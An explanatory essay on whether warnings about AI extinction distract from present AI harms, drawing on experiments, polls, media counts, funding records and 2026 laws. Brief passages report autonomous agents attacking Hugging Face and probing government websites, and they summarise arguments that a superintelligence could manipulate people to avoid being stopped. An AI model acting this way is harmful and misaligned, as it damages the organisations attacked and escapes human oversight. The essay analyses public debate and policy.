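The claim that fluent text leads people to believe chatbots have feelings is wrong about most of the public. Many people do believe that chatbots reason, but given what current models can do, it is hard to call that belief a simple mistake.

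### Whose advice people take

Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether these beliefs affect behaviour. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. The advice came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time, no more often than the participants were on their own. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

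People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent switched more often, by about 0.31 percentage points for each extra point on the intelligence scale. Someone who rated it 80 would therefore switch roughly 12 percentage points more often than someone who rated it 40. Participants who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they didn't switch more often. The correlation between belief in its consciousness and switching was slightly negative, at −0.10, and the data were about fifty times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one.

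This was a correlation, and people may rate ChatGPT as intelligent because they already rely on it for facts. The quiz about populations also tested factual knowledge, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion might matter more when someone wants relationship advice. Still, the result matters for the "cognitive surrender" that Shaw and Nave described. Reminding users that a chatbot has no feelings probably won't make them check its answers, because they don't accept those answers on the belief that it has feelings.

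Beliefs about AI's subjective experience may matter more for fear and blame. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. A strong majority also thought such systems should be accountable for their actions. This is close to Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender's warning that talk of digital minds would shift responsibility away from companies. However, the survey asked about hypothetical systems, and people who would hold those systems accountable might hold their makers accountable too.

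### Describing software as a mind

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that fear directly. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans online to read seven or eight pages about either LLMs or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy next. Some participants read a version with human-like language and others a version without it. For example, they read either that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

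Before and after reading, participants considered short scenarios in which AI had contributed to harm, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. They also answered questions about losing control of AI, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. Hou and colleagues excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 responses.

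They analysed the results with Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the other was inconclusive. The results for LLMs alone were less clear. Seven outcomes favoured no difference, including how responsible people held the developer. Five were inconclusive, including loss of control and the responsibility of the AI itself. One, whether AI would match human teachers, showed weak signs of an effect.

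Hou and colleagues also cite a 2024 study, co-authored by Bender, that found that human-like descriptions had no overall effect on trust in AI products.

A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, so a single reading session can change opinions. Their ranking of the developer's responsibility hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that stories about AI catastrophe make people hold companies less responsible, because the Bayes factor was 3.3 and the scenarios before and after the reading were different. They also described a chatbot in more human-like terms after the reading. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this change strong, but the Bayes factor they report, 2.671, would normally count as weak.

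Hou and colleagues acknowledge that one reading session can't show what effect years of hearing that machines "think" might have. They also changed only the wording of the articles, so they tested the effect of reading an explainer that uses the verb "think", not of being told that scientists have found a chatbot reasoning.

They also did not ask about particular present harms, such as biased hiring or deepfakes. No published experiment appears to have varied claims about machine thought and then measured concern about such harms, though one would not be difficult to run. One group could read that researchers have shown that LLMs reason, another that LLMs only imitate reasoning, and a third something unrelated. Everyone would then divide a sum of money between work on present harms and work on future ones. Until someone runs such an experiment, the link between believing that machines think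 and neglecting present harms is a guess.

### What headlines about extinction do to other worries

There is much better evidence on whether fear of extinction reduces other worries. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses, publishing them before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose convenient ones afterwards.

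Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three of the groups each read five headlines with a few lines of text. One set presented AI as an existential threat, another covered its immediate risks and the third covered its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

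Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study, in February 2024, measured "capability" by asking 3,000 Americans how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be, so in the second study, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact if the problem occurred. The third study, in June, used all three measures with 4,800 Americans.

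The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on each rating. The figures in brackets are P values adjusted for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and if the headlines had changed nothing, three or four of them would have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
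| Capability to cause existential risks, 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate risks, 1–5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause immediate risks, 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks, 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks, 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Reading the existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimated effects on ratings of immediate risks were also positive, and the rise was clear in Study 1. If the distraction hypothesis were true of individuals, these ratings should have fallen. Reading about extinction may have made people think AI more powerful, and therefore more capable of ordinary harm.

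The exception is the rated impact of immediate risks in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold, which is not enough reason to dismiss the result. Study 3 gives a stronger reason for doubt, because it had more participants and found a small rise instead. The P value reported for that rise implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2.

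The same calculation for the likelihood and capability ratings in Study 3 also rules out falls of more than about 0.2 points. So if five headlines distract people at all, they probably don't distract them much. But the two studies differed in other ways. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated only one statement about immediate risks, while participants in Study 3 rated them all. The fall in Study 2 could therefore have been chance, or real for some people or some harms.

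Participants in Study 3 generally thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and that the immediate risks were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because human extinction would be worse than any amount of biased hiring. Perhaps many answers were near the top of the scale, or perhaps participants didn't fully imagine the catastrophe. Either way, the impact rating, the only one that ever fell, looks like a poor measure of how much people think is at stake.

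### What the headline experiments could miss

The distraction hypothesis concerns scarce things such as money and time, but people can raise one rating without lowering another. Suppose someone rates immediate risks at 8 and existential risks at 5, then reads about extinction and raises the second rating to 7 while leaving the first at 8. By Hoes and Gilardi's measure, this person has not been distracted. Yet if the same person had $100 to give away, they might have given $80 to immediate risks and $20 to existential risks before reading, and $55 and $45 afterward. Some of the earlier questionnaires also included a ranking of risks and a petition, but the article bases its conclusion on the separate ratings.

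Participants also read only five headlines, once, whereas the public has seen such warnings for years, and saw far more of them in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the post in which Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. Fewer people saw the post than the view count suggests, and many of them will have scrolled past it. But months of repetition could have effects that five headlines don't, in either direction.

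Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. These participants probably spend more time online than average and may already have firm opinions about AI. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the effect could differ in the rest of the population.

The headlines were also about catastrophe rather than whether AI thinks, so they test only the last step of the critics' argument. The participants were members of the public, who don't decide what newspapers print or what parliaments debate.

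In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is more cautious than the paper's title. The experiments support little more than that, but the result is still useful because the critics often write as if the effect were automatic.

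### How people rank their worries

Opinion polls can show whether other worries faded as extinction warnings spread, but they can't isolate the effect of those warnings. Fear of extinction is now widespread. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, a Politico poll of 2,064 adults found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to TheBlaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* adds the three groups together, so its figure includes people who see only a moderate risk.

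Concern about more ordinary harms has stayed high. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), a survey of 1,519 people in May, found that 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 82% about job losses and 81% about bias. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that job loss was the leading fear in a YouGov poll of nearly 52,000 Americans, conducted for Anthropic in late 2025. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found that worry about job losses was still rising.

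About two-thirds of Democrats said in an Associated Press poll in September 2026 that they were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, Common Dreams reports. In a Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

These findings don't look like crowding out, but they can't rule it out, because worry about jobs or the environment might have risen even faster without talk of extinction. Companies also announced layoffs and built data centres during these years, which gave people reasons to worry that were unrelated to anyone's warnings.

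Few polls make people choose between worries about AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll that did, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, also found more worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

These results don't show that present harms concern people more than future ones, because the questions don't separate risks by whether they have already happened. Using AI to build a biological weapon would be human misuse, which hasn't happened yet as far as anyone knows, while autonomous agents have already attacked Hugging Face.

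*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study that compared 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came out well ahead of the rest. Misinformation and scams are already common. The fear of authoritarian control is partly about the future, but it doesn't depend on machines that think or escape control.

Many of the most quoted results come from questions that let people agree with everything. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about eight in ten Americans think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many want the government to protect workers. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But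 voters could agree without giving any other risk a lower priority, because the statement places extinction risk "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war.

Voters rank AI low when they compare it with other political issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the beginning of June. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. Nearly everyone who thought extinction likely considered two other issues more important. Some of them may have thought that politicians could do nothing about it, and others may not have meant their answer very seriously. The poll was conducted before the September warnings, which could have changed the ranking.

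In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who campaign against existential risk, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which might move them to act. Messages about risks to jobs and children showed the most potential, and those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letters of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

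Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy groups and want people to mobilise, so their preprint is partly a strategy document. They attribute the failure of extinction messages partly to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, but the message test doesn't show that this is the reason. They take the risk of extinction seriously, but recommend that campaigners talk to the public about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Campaigners who follow this advice will draw more attention to present harms because they are worried about extinction.

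## Where press coverage, money and law have gone

Experiments can show how a headline about extinction changes a reader's worries, but not what editors leave out of newspapers or which grants foundations turn down. Records of articles, grants and laws are better evidence of those decisions. They show little sign that attention to existential risk has reduced attention to present harms, though most lack the comparison needed to settle the question.

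### Count, share and the missing comparison

Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles on AI risks one year and 300 the next, and the share about existential risk rises from 5% to 25%. If all the others are about present harms, the number of articles on present harms rises from 95 to 225, while their share falls from 95% to 75%. Critics of extinction talk can cite the falling share and defenders the rising number, and both will be accurate.

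Neither figure shows whether anything was crowded out. That depends on T, the number of articles that newspapers would have published in the second year if the existential share had stayed at 5%. Of these, 0.95 × T would have been about present harms, so

effect on present-harm coverage = 225 − 0.95 × T

| Articles without the extra extinction talk (T) | Of these, on present harms | Effect of the extra talk |
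|---|---|---|
| 160 | 152 | +73 |
| 200 | 190 | +35 |
| 237 | 225 | 0 |
| 300 | 285 | −60 |

In the last row, newspapers would have published 300 articles anyway, so each extra article about extinction replaced one about a present harm. Anyone who sees displacement in these figures is therefore assuming that coverage would have grown from 100 articles to more than 237 without the extra articles about extinction. That much growth was quite possible after the release of ChatGPT, but T can't be measured.

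The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors AI incidents reported in the news. It says incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. AI news also includes product launches and company results, so the fall doesn't mean that stories about extinction displaced coverage of incidents.

Present harms also compete with one another for press coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and finds that some have gained share while others have declined or come and gone. A wave of stories about deepfakes can reduce privacy's share even if there is no coverage of extinction.

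### What newspapers printed

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the broadest count of press coverage. The researchers collected English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to identify and classify the negative effects of AI described in each. This left 16,312 articles. An article could fall into several categories, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

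| Category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, damage to self-worth |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual images of people who never consented |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

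Existential risk clearly didn't dominate this coverage, even though the period includes the open letters of 2023. Societal risks received seven times as many articles, though that category also includes fears about the future, such as AI taking over jobs or destabilising financial markets. The critics can also point to the bottom of the table, where existential risk received almost four times as many articles as damage to the environment.

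Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they identified, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. In a test sample, GPT-4o put 14.6% of the effects in a plainly wrong category. Such errors distort small categories most. If 70 articles in 1,000 are really about existential risk and the software wrongly adds 3% of the other 930, the count rises to 98, or 40% too high. The same error rate would inflate a category of 500 articles by only 3%. An average over almost three years could also hide a short period in 2023 when stories about extinction did crowd out others.

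Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and environmental risk less often (0.7% against 2.4%). This does not by itself show that coverage of existential risk displaced coverage of environmental risk, because newspapers that take little interest in carbon emissions generally would probably have ignored those from data centres anyway.

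The choice of categories can also mislead. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, covers six countries and uses a different list of risks, with no separate heading for extinction. The nearest heading, on the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, applied to 20.0% of the American articles. Under it, right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. The 20% therefore includes complaints about faulty products and is not the share of doomsday coverage.

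Studies that compare press coverage before and after ChatGPT give better evidence of how the coverage changed. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that in Sweden, articles arguing about short-term risks increased more from January 2023 than articles about long-term ones, though most articles made no central argument about risk. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. That study counts language about a dangerous superintelligence and a dangerous medical chatbot the same way, so the increase doesn't support either side of the debate.

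*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined three leading American daily newspapers and found that they emphasised AI's everyday uses and current impacts over speculation about its future. The critics' complaint fits some weeks of coverage much better than the daily output of such papers.

Their complaint that technology companies dominate the discussion has better support, but that dominance predates the extinction warnings. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 British study in which nearly 60% of articles about AI were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Talk of extinction may have helped executives keep that position in 2023.

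AI coverage may also have displaced coverage of other subjects, such as climate change. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that around 10% of their coverage between January 2025 and June 2026 mentioned AI, while far less mentioned climate change. He doesn't show that one caused the other, but editors making room for a story about superintelligence could easily drop one about a heatwave.

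### Searches and grants in 2023

After the risk of extinction from AI became a public subject in the spring of 2023, Google searches for AI ethics were about one standard deviation higher than in the months just after ChatGPT's release. Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations and searches for algorithmic bias by half a standard deviation, while searches for autonomous weapons fell by half a standard deviation.

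AI was becoming more popular overall, which alone would raise most of these numbers. A statistical model can partly adjust for this by comparing periods with equal search interest in AI but different search interest in existential risk. In data from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most other topics, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

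Searches for copyright rose, but this model implies they would have risen more if people had searched less for existential risk, which is why the missing comparison matters. The model assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, though a big news story about a chatbot could influence both. In addition, many people who search for copyright have no interest in AI.

Funding is more limited than searches, so the debate should divert it more easily. The Ford Foundation, a large American funder, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Its support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year between the same dates. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms,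 but did not say over how many years.

These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding for the critics of extinction talk, but not a slower effect. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so the ones from August 2023 may have been under discussion before the spring. A few grants also don't show total funding for the field. Comparing the two kinds of work would require figures for spending on each over the same years, and a rule for classifying research that serves both, such as making models harder to misuse.

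Whether funding for existential risk takes money from work on present-day AI risks depends on where that money would have gone otherwise. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) states that doomsday predictions shape funding in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, but it takes this claim from other work and doesn't measure the effect. Even if the claim is right, the money might otherwise have gone to malaria prevention or work against pandemics, which donors in that movement also fund. A donor who moves $1 million from malaria prevention to AI safety takes money from important work, but not from work on present-day AI risks such as biased hiring software.

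### What governance documents make visible

The critics' claim about institutions is strongest on agendas. Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that prominent international initiatives have over-emphasised technical safety and catastrophic or existential risk, drawing attention away from pressing social problems. They call the result a "visibility gap" between real consequences and speculative risks. Their examples are the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries discussed common rules for AI.

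The summit's programme supports them. Of its four round tables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said that existing international processes and national laws were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation. This division is reasonable as long as someone does address those problems, but it does little for a person wrongly refused a loan by an automated system if their own government has no plans to act.

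Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers about the harms of large AI models and sorted what they found into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. Their review is good evidence that researchers had documented many harms by 2023, which makes neglect harder to excuse. But they didn't measure how much space governance documents give to each kind of risk, so the review doesn't show whether governments neglected those harms. Two international meetings are a small sample for judging that.

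CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative classified more than 950 governance documents by the risks they cover. The researchers first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. According to their preliminary findings, the documents most often covered governance failures, security weaknesses in AI systems, and lack of transparency. The least covered risks were the welfare and rights of AI systems, dangers from interactions between AI systems, and human effort losing economic and cultural value.

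Neither camp in the distraction debate would have predicted this list. The welfare of AI systems ranks near the bottom, which would be surprising if fear of thinking machines had taken over governance. The low ranking of human effort does fit the critics' concerns, since artists and other workers have complained about it for years. Dangers from interacting systems were also neglected, although hundreds of agents worked together in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

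Six documents give little basis for trusting a model with 950, and a count of documents gives a binding law the same weight as a page of voluntary advice. A legislator can also mention a risk in a preamble and then do nothing about it. A study of which risks governments take seriously would have to record what each document requires, who must comply, and the consequences of not complying.

It is possible to compare such records with expert opinion. In a 2026 study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and see anonymous feedback from the others in between. As TechTarget reports, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if current trends continue. Five stayed above 10% even on the assumption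 of better safeguards:

- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- concentration of power

"Catastrophic" in this study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic losses, or comparable harm. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so the threshold is far below human extinction and the results can't be used as estimates of existential risk. But the list includes risks that each of the two camps usually treats as its own, and an expert who worries about unemployment on that scale is worried about both the present and the future.

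TechTarget argues that the real divide in policy is between security and everything else. After reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed, the Trump administration issued an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government early access to advanced models. Fairness, accountability and the effects on workers received much less urgent treatment. A plausible reason is that governments already have agencies, budgets and laws for security threats, whereas no single office is responsible for unfair hiring by software. If so, present harms might receive the same low priority even if nobody had heard of superintelligence.

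### From a resignation to the White House

In September 2026, one person's warning about AI reached the press and then government. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been there for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He gave up money by leaving, so his warning is harder to dismiss as an attempt to raise the company's value.

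Evan Hubinger's public support made the story bigger. Coxon then gave interviews to CNN, the Wall Street Journal and WIRED, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Fox also interviewed him. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that criticized the story, lists Variety, TIME and NBC News among those that covered it.

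Some of what he said in these interviews was less alarming than the headlines. He told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now" and that current models could, at worst, perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure. He called incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face warning shots. The full interview covered a present harm as well as a future one.

Press coverage included some skepticism. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic sells shares to the public. But questioning his motives is different from asking how he arrived at his number. In Prospect, Emily Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with industry insiders taken at their word and critics confined to a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science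 policy at University College London, warns in the same essay that rules built around "a future fantasy" distract from the hard work of governing existing technology.

Fortune suggests that the post succeeded because AI was already causing people trouble, which made them ready to listen to a warning about extinction. If so, present harms drew attention to existential risk, which partly reverses the distraction hypothesis, and the influence may have run in both directions. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, hardly anyone tracked public opposition to data centres. Opinion turned in February and March 2026, when several polls found majorities against them for the first time. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices.

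The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Models had also become much more capable between 2024 and 2026, and agents had attacked real organisations that summer. Any of these changes could have made the same post more believable.

Politicians responded quickly, though mostly with proposals. Axios reports that by 9 September Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for other senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

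The accord came three weeks after Coxon's post, but the post may not have led to it. In between, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and that alone might have persuaded a president who was unmoved by philosophical arguments about extinction. The companies may also have preferred a voluntary accord to the laws that legislators were discussing. Anyone judging the resignation's influence would need to know what the White House was planning before 8 September.

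### The laws of 2026, sorted by risk

The binding AI rules of 2026 mostly address present-day harms, which suggests that concern about existential risk has not dominated lawmaking. California has banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. The European Union has banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The main binding measures that address existential risk are the new laws on auditing frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

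| Measure | Main risk it addresses | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| California's ban on AI-only firing decisions | Unfair treatment of workers now | Yes |
| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | Sexual abuse with existing tools | Yes |
| EU delay of duties for high-risk systems | Postpones protection against present harms | Yes |
| Audit laws for frontier developers | Severe harm from the most capable models | Yes |
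| US executive order on early access to models | Cyberattacks and other misuse, now and later | No |
| White House accord | Loss of control and other dangers of superintelligence | No |
| Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence | Loss of control and extinction | Not law |

Several of these measures could reduce both present-day risks and more serious future ones. An auditor who checks whether a company can contain its agents reduces the chance of another attack like the one on Hugging Face, and might also prevent something much worse. Early access to a model can help a government find a flaw that criminals would soon use. Grouping laws by what their supporters feared would therefore give different results from grouping them by what they prevent.

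The EU's delay of its duties for high-risk AI systems is the most important example of a possible setback in addressing present harms. The package that banned intimate imagery also postponed some of these duties to December 2027 and others to August 2028. They apply to uses such as recruitment and credit, where people already complain of discrimination. But the EU presented the package as a way to simplify the rules for business, and companies that find the duties expensive have a reason to lobby against them whatever they believe about extinction.

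This suggests that both camps share a rival in people who oppose regulating AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos: one from an institute that fears extinction, one from DAIR, and one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible and treats regulation as an enemy. Three texts can't show what persuades governments, but a legislature may neglect present harms because it doesn't want to regulate AI at all. In that case, persuading everyone to stop talking about superintelligence would not help a campaigner against biased software.

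### How to find the cause

Records like these can refute the crudest version of the distraction hypothesis, in which governments and newspapers stopped dealing with present harms once people began discussing extinction. They can't measure a partial effect, because models improved and users, harms, investment and warnings all increased over the same period after 2022.

Researchers could do better by comparing newspapers that gave Coxon's warning heavy coverage with newspapers that hardly mentioned it. Suppose articles on present harms rose from 40 to 50 a week in the first group and from 40 to 56 in the second. The warning may then have kept the first group from publishing six more articles a week. This estimate assumes that coverage in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the warning. It would be wrong if the second group consisted of local papers that were already covering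 a fight over a data centre.

Chance overlaps in the news could help with that problem. When a warning about AI appears on the same day as an earthquake or a surprise election result, it gets less space for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers could compare coverage of present harms after these warnings with coverage after warnings that had no such competition. With enough cases over several years, the difference would approximate the result of an experiment on editors.

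Legislatures are harder to study in this way because each country has only one, and it passes few laws on AI. Their hearing schedules may be more useful than the laws they pass. If a committee cancels a hearing on hiring software to hold one on superintelligence, one topic has displaced the other, and there should be a record of it. The record would also show whether the cancelled hearing took place a month later, or whether the hearing on superintelligence replaced one on farm subsidies instead.

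## How to divide effort between present and future risks

The surveys and records tentatively suggest that talk of extinction takes little attention away from present harms. Even if that's right, money, researchers and parliamentary time are limited, and someone has to decide how to divide them. A foundation can't spend the same money on reducing bias in hiring software and on research into controlling superintelligence. Most people in this debate think both problems deserve some effort, but they disagree about how to weigh present harm against possible future harm.

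### The case for putting present harms first

We know without forecasting that AI systems discriminate and that people use them for fraud and sexual abuse. The victims are particular people, and many have a complaint against a particular company. If an employer's software wrongly rejects someone, the employer owes that person something, which is different from doing good in general. On this view, present harms come first because they are wrongs that someone has a duty to put right, even if the same money might prevent more suffering elsewhere.

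People who work on present harms can also find out whether their remedies work. Loi and colleagues describe how AlgorithmWatch studied chatbots' safeguards against misinformation during elections in Germany and Switzerland and found that the safeguards didn't effectively recognise regional candidates. A company can correct such a fault, and researchers can repeat the test at the next election. A donor who pays for research on superintelligence may wait decades to learn whether it helped, and if no catastrophe happens, they won't know whether the research prevented one.

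We have good reason to expect money spent on present harms to achieve something, because we get feedback on whether it works. That feedback doesn't show that present harms are larger than others, since how easily we can measure a problem has little to do with its size.

### The case for preparing early

The case for working on future risks begins with scale, since even the worst harm from AI so far is tiny compared with the death of everyone alive. People also couldn't recover from extinction, whereas an employer can replace a biased program and compensate its victims. Swoboda and colleagues point out that if superintelligent AI does threaten humanity's existence, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly. Engineers usually make technology safer by studying accidents, but nobody would be left to study this one, which is another reason to start early.

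Some critics reply that there will be plenty of chances to stop. Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve us because it would depend on people for electricity and computer chips, as we depend on plants for oxygen. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and people could change course at many points before then.

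Swoboda and colleagues doubt that we could rely on having a chance to intervene after someone had built a superintelligence. By definition it would be much better than people at planning and persuasion, so it might make money on the financial markets or manipulate the public into giving it what it needed. This reasoning is hard to test, because one can credit an imaginary system with whatever ability the argument requires. But if the reasoning is even partly right, the useful chances come before a superintelligence is built, and using them takes preparation. Somebody has to be able to recognise a dangerous system before its release and have the authority to stop it.

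Warning signs might also come late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some abilities have appeared suddenly while overall performance improved steadily. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, but a government that waits for a clear demonstration of danger may have little time to act.

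### How small a chance is worth studying

Price and Connelly's argument doesn't depend on believing that a catastrophe is likely. It starts from a rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than running some unnecessary tests. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

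The main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them the night before the launch. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) suggests commercial aviation as a safety standard for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million has a serious accident. Price regards this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. He argues that anyone who dismisses the risk from AI would have to show that it is below this limit, and he thinks the editors of *Nature* couldn't possibly have done so when they called the warnings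 fearmongering.

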